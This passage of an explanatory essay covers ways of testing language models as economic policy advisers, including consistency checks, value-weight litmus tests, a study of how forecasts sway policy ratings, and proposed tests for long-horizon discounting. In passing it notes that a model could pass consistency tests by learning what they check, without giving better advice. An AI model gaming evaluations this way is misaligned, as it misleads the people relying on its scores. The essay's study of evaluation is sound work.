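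Alexander and Kling didn't swap the order of Yes and No, so they can't tell how much of the flat response to price comes from the wording. They plan to run that check. With ten votes at each price, a share near one half has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. They wrote down their predictions for the region and income tests before the second round, but the first round was exploratory. The companies could also have changed the two newest language models between the rounds while keeping the same model names. The results come from one survey about one good.

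A tester can reduce the sampling noise if a language model's internal scores are open to inspection. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reads the probability of each option from those scores instead of sampling many answers. This works only when the model answers immediately with a single word. Reasoning changed Claude Haiku 4.5's figures, which suggests that such immediate answers may differ from considered advice.

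Alexander and Kling stress that passing these tests shows an adviser's answers are coherent, not that they are correct. A language model could pass by recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distance, without weighing anything in the scenario. It may also have learned what the tests check for from economics texts in its training data.

In forecasting, researchers can measure how closely consistency tracks accuracy, because the outcomes eventually become known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reports that the link depends heavily on the check. Consistency between conditional probabilities correlated with forecasting performance at more than 0.9, while some other logical checks were only weakly related to it. Attempts to make the forecasters more consistent tended to improve results only on the check they targeted. A developer who trained a language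 model to pass the water-quality tests might therefore raise its scores without improving its advice.

### Measuring value weights without marking them

Consistency tests don't show what an adviser values. *EconEvals* measures this with what it calls litmus tests, in which a language model chooses between conflicting goals and no balance between them counts as correct. Each test gives a litmus score for which goal the language model favors, a reliability score for how consistently it does so, and a competency score for how well it does when told exactly what to aim for. The competency score matters because a language model that can't pursue one goal competently isn't really choosing a balance between two.

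In one test, a language model assigns four workers to tasks in each of 30 periods. Larger tasks pay more, and the company earns most when its most productive workers get them. Paying everyone equally costs the company about 30% of the highest possible revenue. The instructions are to raise revenue and reduce differences in pay, with no guidance on how much each matters. A score of 0 means full equality and 1 means full efficiency.

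Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69, and the other 15 language models scored below 0.35. Claude Opus 4.1's average of 0.19 shows why the reliability score is needed. Each of its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so it sometimes favoured equality and sometimes strongly favoured revenue. Its reliability was 0.65, compared with 0.98 for Claude Opus 4.5, although both models pursued either goal alone very competently.

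In another *EconEvals* litmus test, models choose between money now and money later. Reliability, which measures how closely the choices fit a single interest rate, ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. On the 27-question patience test that Rios-Sialer and colleagues used, Claude's and Gemini's answers were 93% consistent, compared with 96% for a group of people.

A single rate can still hide differences between short and long delays. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's implied rate was 24.8% a year for a delay of one month but 9% for five years, while GPT-5's stayed close to 5% throughout. On $100, 24.8% a year is about $2 for a month's wait. That could be compensation for the inconvenience of waiting, which would add little to the annual rate over five years, and one of Gemini's explanations mentioned this.

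Another way to find value weights is to vary a policy's predicted outcomes and see which ones change the verdict. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) had GPT-4o mini act as a minister or central banker and rate five policies, such as a fiscal stimulus, from 0 (reject) to 100 (adopt). Each policy came with two-year forecasts of seven outcomes, each either high or low, which makes 128 combinations per policy and 640 in all. Chupilkin ran each combination 100 times.

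| Difference in the forecast | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Higher inequality | −14.3 |
| Greater risk of bank trouble | −12.7 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 |
| Higher inflation | −7.1 |
| Faster growth | +2.9 |

Chupilkin repeated the stimulus question with four other language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Unemployment had the largest effect on all of them, from 12 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He concludes that language models lean left on economic policy. Because the prompt supplied the forecasts, this pattern concerns values more than facts, unlike the ideological gap in predicting published findings.

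The ranking depends partly on how large a change each forecast described. The two inflation forecasts were three percentage points apart (5% and 2%), but the two growth forecasts were only 1.5 points apart. Per percentage point, inflation and growth moved the rating by nearly the same amount, about 2.4 and 2.0. Chupilkin acknowledges that using only a high and a low version is a limitation. With more levels, a tester could see whether the language models respond to how high inflation is or only to whether it is higher.

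Growth also matters less over the two-year horizon than it would in a long-run decision. An extra 1.5 points of growth makes a country about 3% richer after two years, but roughly doubles its income if sustained for 50. A tester could repeat the experiment with forecasts for 2, 10 and 50 years and check whether the models give growth more weight as the horizon lengthens. All five language models date from early 2025 or before, so newer models may weigh the outcomes differently.

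Supplying the forecasts also makes it easier to separate values from beliefs. Helzner tried to estimate values, beliefs and consistency from simulated choices under uncertainty. With realistic amounts of data, the method recovered consistency well but beliefs and values only weakly.

### Five proposed tests for long horizons

The five proposed tests below apply the same method to decisions that span decades or centuries. In each, the language model advises a government, and the tester asks related questions in separate conversations, repeating them often enough to rule out chance. Answers that fail a test could still follow from a reasonable view, so the question should exclude that view, or the tester should read the language model's reasons before marking an error.

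**How long a benefit lasts.** A flood barrier that protects a city for 100 years should be worth at least as much as one that gives the same yearly protection for 50. The tester can find the highest tax that the language model would recommend for each barrier, as in the water-quality experiment. With a constant discount rate r, the value of the longer-lasting barrier divided by that of the shorter-lasting one is

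1 + 1 / (1 + r)^50

The ratio is 2 if r is zero, 1.37 if r is 2% and 1.09 if r is 5%. A ratio below 1 is inconsistent whatever the value of r, and a ratio above 2 implies that r is negative. Between 1 and 2, the ratio shows how much weight the language model gives to the later 50 years. When r is high, the two values are so close that the tax levels need to be finely spaced.

Someone could prefer the shorter-lived barrier on principle. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that one generation has no right to bind the next, and a barrier that wears out in 2076 lets the people alive then decide what to do with their coast. An evaluator can remove this reason by adding to the question that those people may take down the longer-lived barrier at no cost.

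A model's verdict should stay the same when a question presents the same facts in different words. For example, one version could state that a barrier will keep 700 of 1,000 homes dry in 2126, and another that 300 of the homes will flood with the barrier and all 1,000 without it.

Rewording a question can easily change more than its wording. *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (Frederick, 2003) surveyed 401 people about programmes that save lives now or in future generations. The weight they appeared to give future lives varied greatly with the question, partly because different questions made them think of different relevant considerations. Venmans and Groom (2021) found that people were more averse to inequality when environmental quality was getting worse over time (2.0) than when it was improving (1.4). Someone who thinks it is worse to take something from future people than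 to fail to give them something extra could defend that difference. A language model that changed its verdict for this reason would be responding to a moral distinction, so the two versions of a test question must not differ in who caused the harm or what people had before.

A change of verdict isn't always an error, even when the facts are identical. Helzner describes a theory by the philosopher Isaac Levi in which two options can be incomparable, so that neither is better but they aren't equally good. An adviser may then pick either one. The tester can check for incomparability by slightly improving one option. This should settle the choice if the options were equally good, but may not if they were incomparable.

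**Stated and implied discount rates.** The tester asks the language model which discount rate the government should use and, in other conversations, whether the government should adopt particular policies. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) draws the same distinction between a language model's stated general principles and its choices in concrete cases. If the model's stated rate is 2%, preventing $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $138,000 today, so the model should recommend paying $100,000 now to prevent it, but not $200,000.

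A mismatch could come from a defensible way of handling disagreement about discount rates. Suppose an adviser considers 1% and 5% equally reasonable and averages the present values they give. For a benefit one year away, the average corresponds to a rate of about 3%. For $1 million in 100 years, the average is $189,000, which corresponds to only 1.7%. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) explains that the rate falls because people with high rates give the distant future almost no weight, so people with low rates determine most of its value. This adviser could say "3%" and still recommend paying $150,000 for the $1 million benefit, although a constant 3% would justify only $52,000. Evaluators could avoid marking this as an error by asking for a separate rate for each horizon.

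**Plans that change with the date.** In one conversation, set in 2026, the language model advises whether to plan to spend $450,000 in 2076 to prevent $1 million of damage in 2126. In another, set in 2076, it advises whether to go ahead. All the forecasts have proved accurate and nothing else has changed. The two answers should match under any constant discount rate.

This time, suppose that one citizen uses the 1% rate and another uses the 5% rate, and that the government averages the weights they give to each date. The table shows the most that each would spend in 2076 to prevent the damage.

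| | Judged in 2026 | Judged in 2076 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen with a rate of 1% | $608,000 | $608,000 |
| Citizen with a rate of 5% | $87,000 | $87,000 |
| Government that averages the two | $543,000 | $348,000 |

Neither citizen changes their mind, but the government plans the spending in 2026 and cancels it in 2076. In 2026, the two dates being compared are so distant that the impatient citizen hardly affects the result. In 2076, that citizen's reluctance to pay counts in full.

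*Collective dynamic choice* (2015) proves that this problem is general. If people discount the future at different rates, any efficient way of combining their preferences is inconsistent over time unless one person dictates the outcome. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency, which requires that the best plan today remain the best plan later, from time invariance, which requires that preferences stay the same when every date moves by the same amount. The government in the example could keep its plan by using its 2026 weights forever, but then it would treat the same choice differently depending on the calendar year.

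The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes another excuse for inconsistent choices over time, which is that they may be inevitable if a person has changed so much that no lasting concerns remain. The same excuse could apply to a country in 2076, since many of the people who made the plan will have died. A reversal should count as an error only if the question specifies one decision-maker with a constant discount rate and the same goals at both dates.

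**Circular rankings.** If a language model prefers a sea wall to a railway and the railway to a new forest, it shouldn't prefer the forest to the sea wall. A government that followed such advice could pay a little for each switch and end up with the project it started with. The 12 language models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* almost never ranked investments in a circle, but each investment had only two features, its expected return and its risk. Projects whose benefits arrive in different decades would be a harder test.

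Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when every voter is consistent. *Collective dynamic choice* proves that this can happen when citizens with different discount rates vote on how to spread consumption over time. A language model that correctly predicts a parliament's vote on each pair of projects may therefore give circular answers, so evaluators have to ask which project it recommends rather than which one would win.
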